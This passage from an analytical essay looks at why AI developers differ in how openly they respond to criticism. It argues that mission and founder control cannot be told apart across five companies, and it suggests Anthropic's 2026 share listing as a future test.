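The first four factors in the table vary together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a safety mission and outspoken safety staff, and have neither a single controlling founder nor a leader who ran a scandal-hit social network. Meta and xAI are the reverse on all four, so only two of the 16 possible combinations occur among the five companies. The comparison therefore can't settle whether the mission or founder control matters, because both explanations predict the same result for every company in the table.

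A safety mission attracts staff who care about safety, and some of them later become the company's best-informed critics. Their complaints make good news stories because these critics can quote the promises that drew them to the company. A mission may therefore increase both the criticism a company gets and its readiness to answer, which would make it harder to separate the effect of criticism from the effect of critics choosing responsive companies.

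A developer that combined the factors differently, such as one with a safety mission and a single controlling founder, would separate two explanations that the present five can't. Changes inside one company could also help if they came one at a time. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave it public shareholders but left its mission and its founders' narrow majority in place. If Anthropic becomes less willing to publish bad news in 2027, the stock market will be a plausible cause, although the company's models will also have changed by then.
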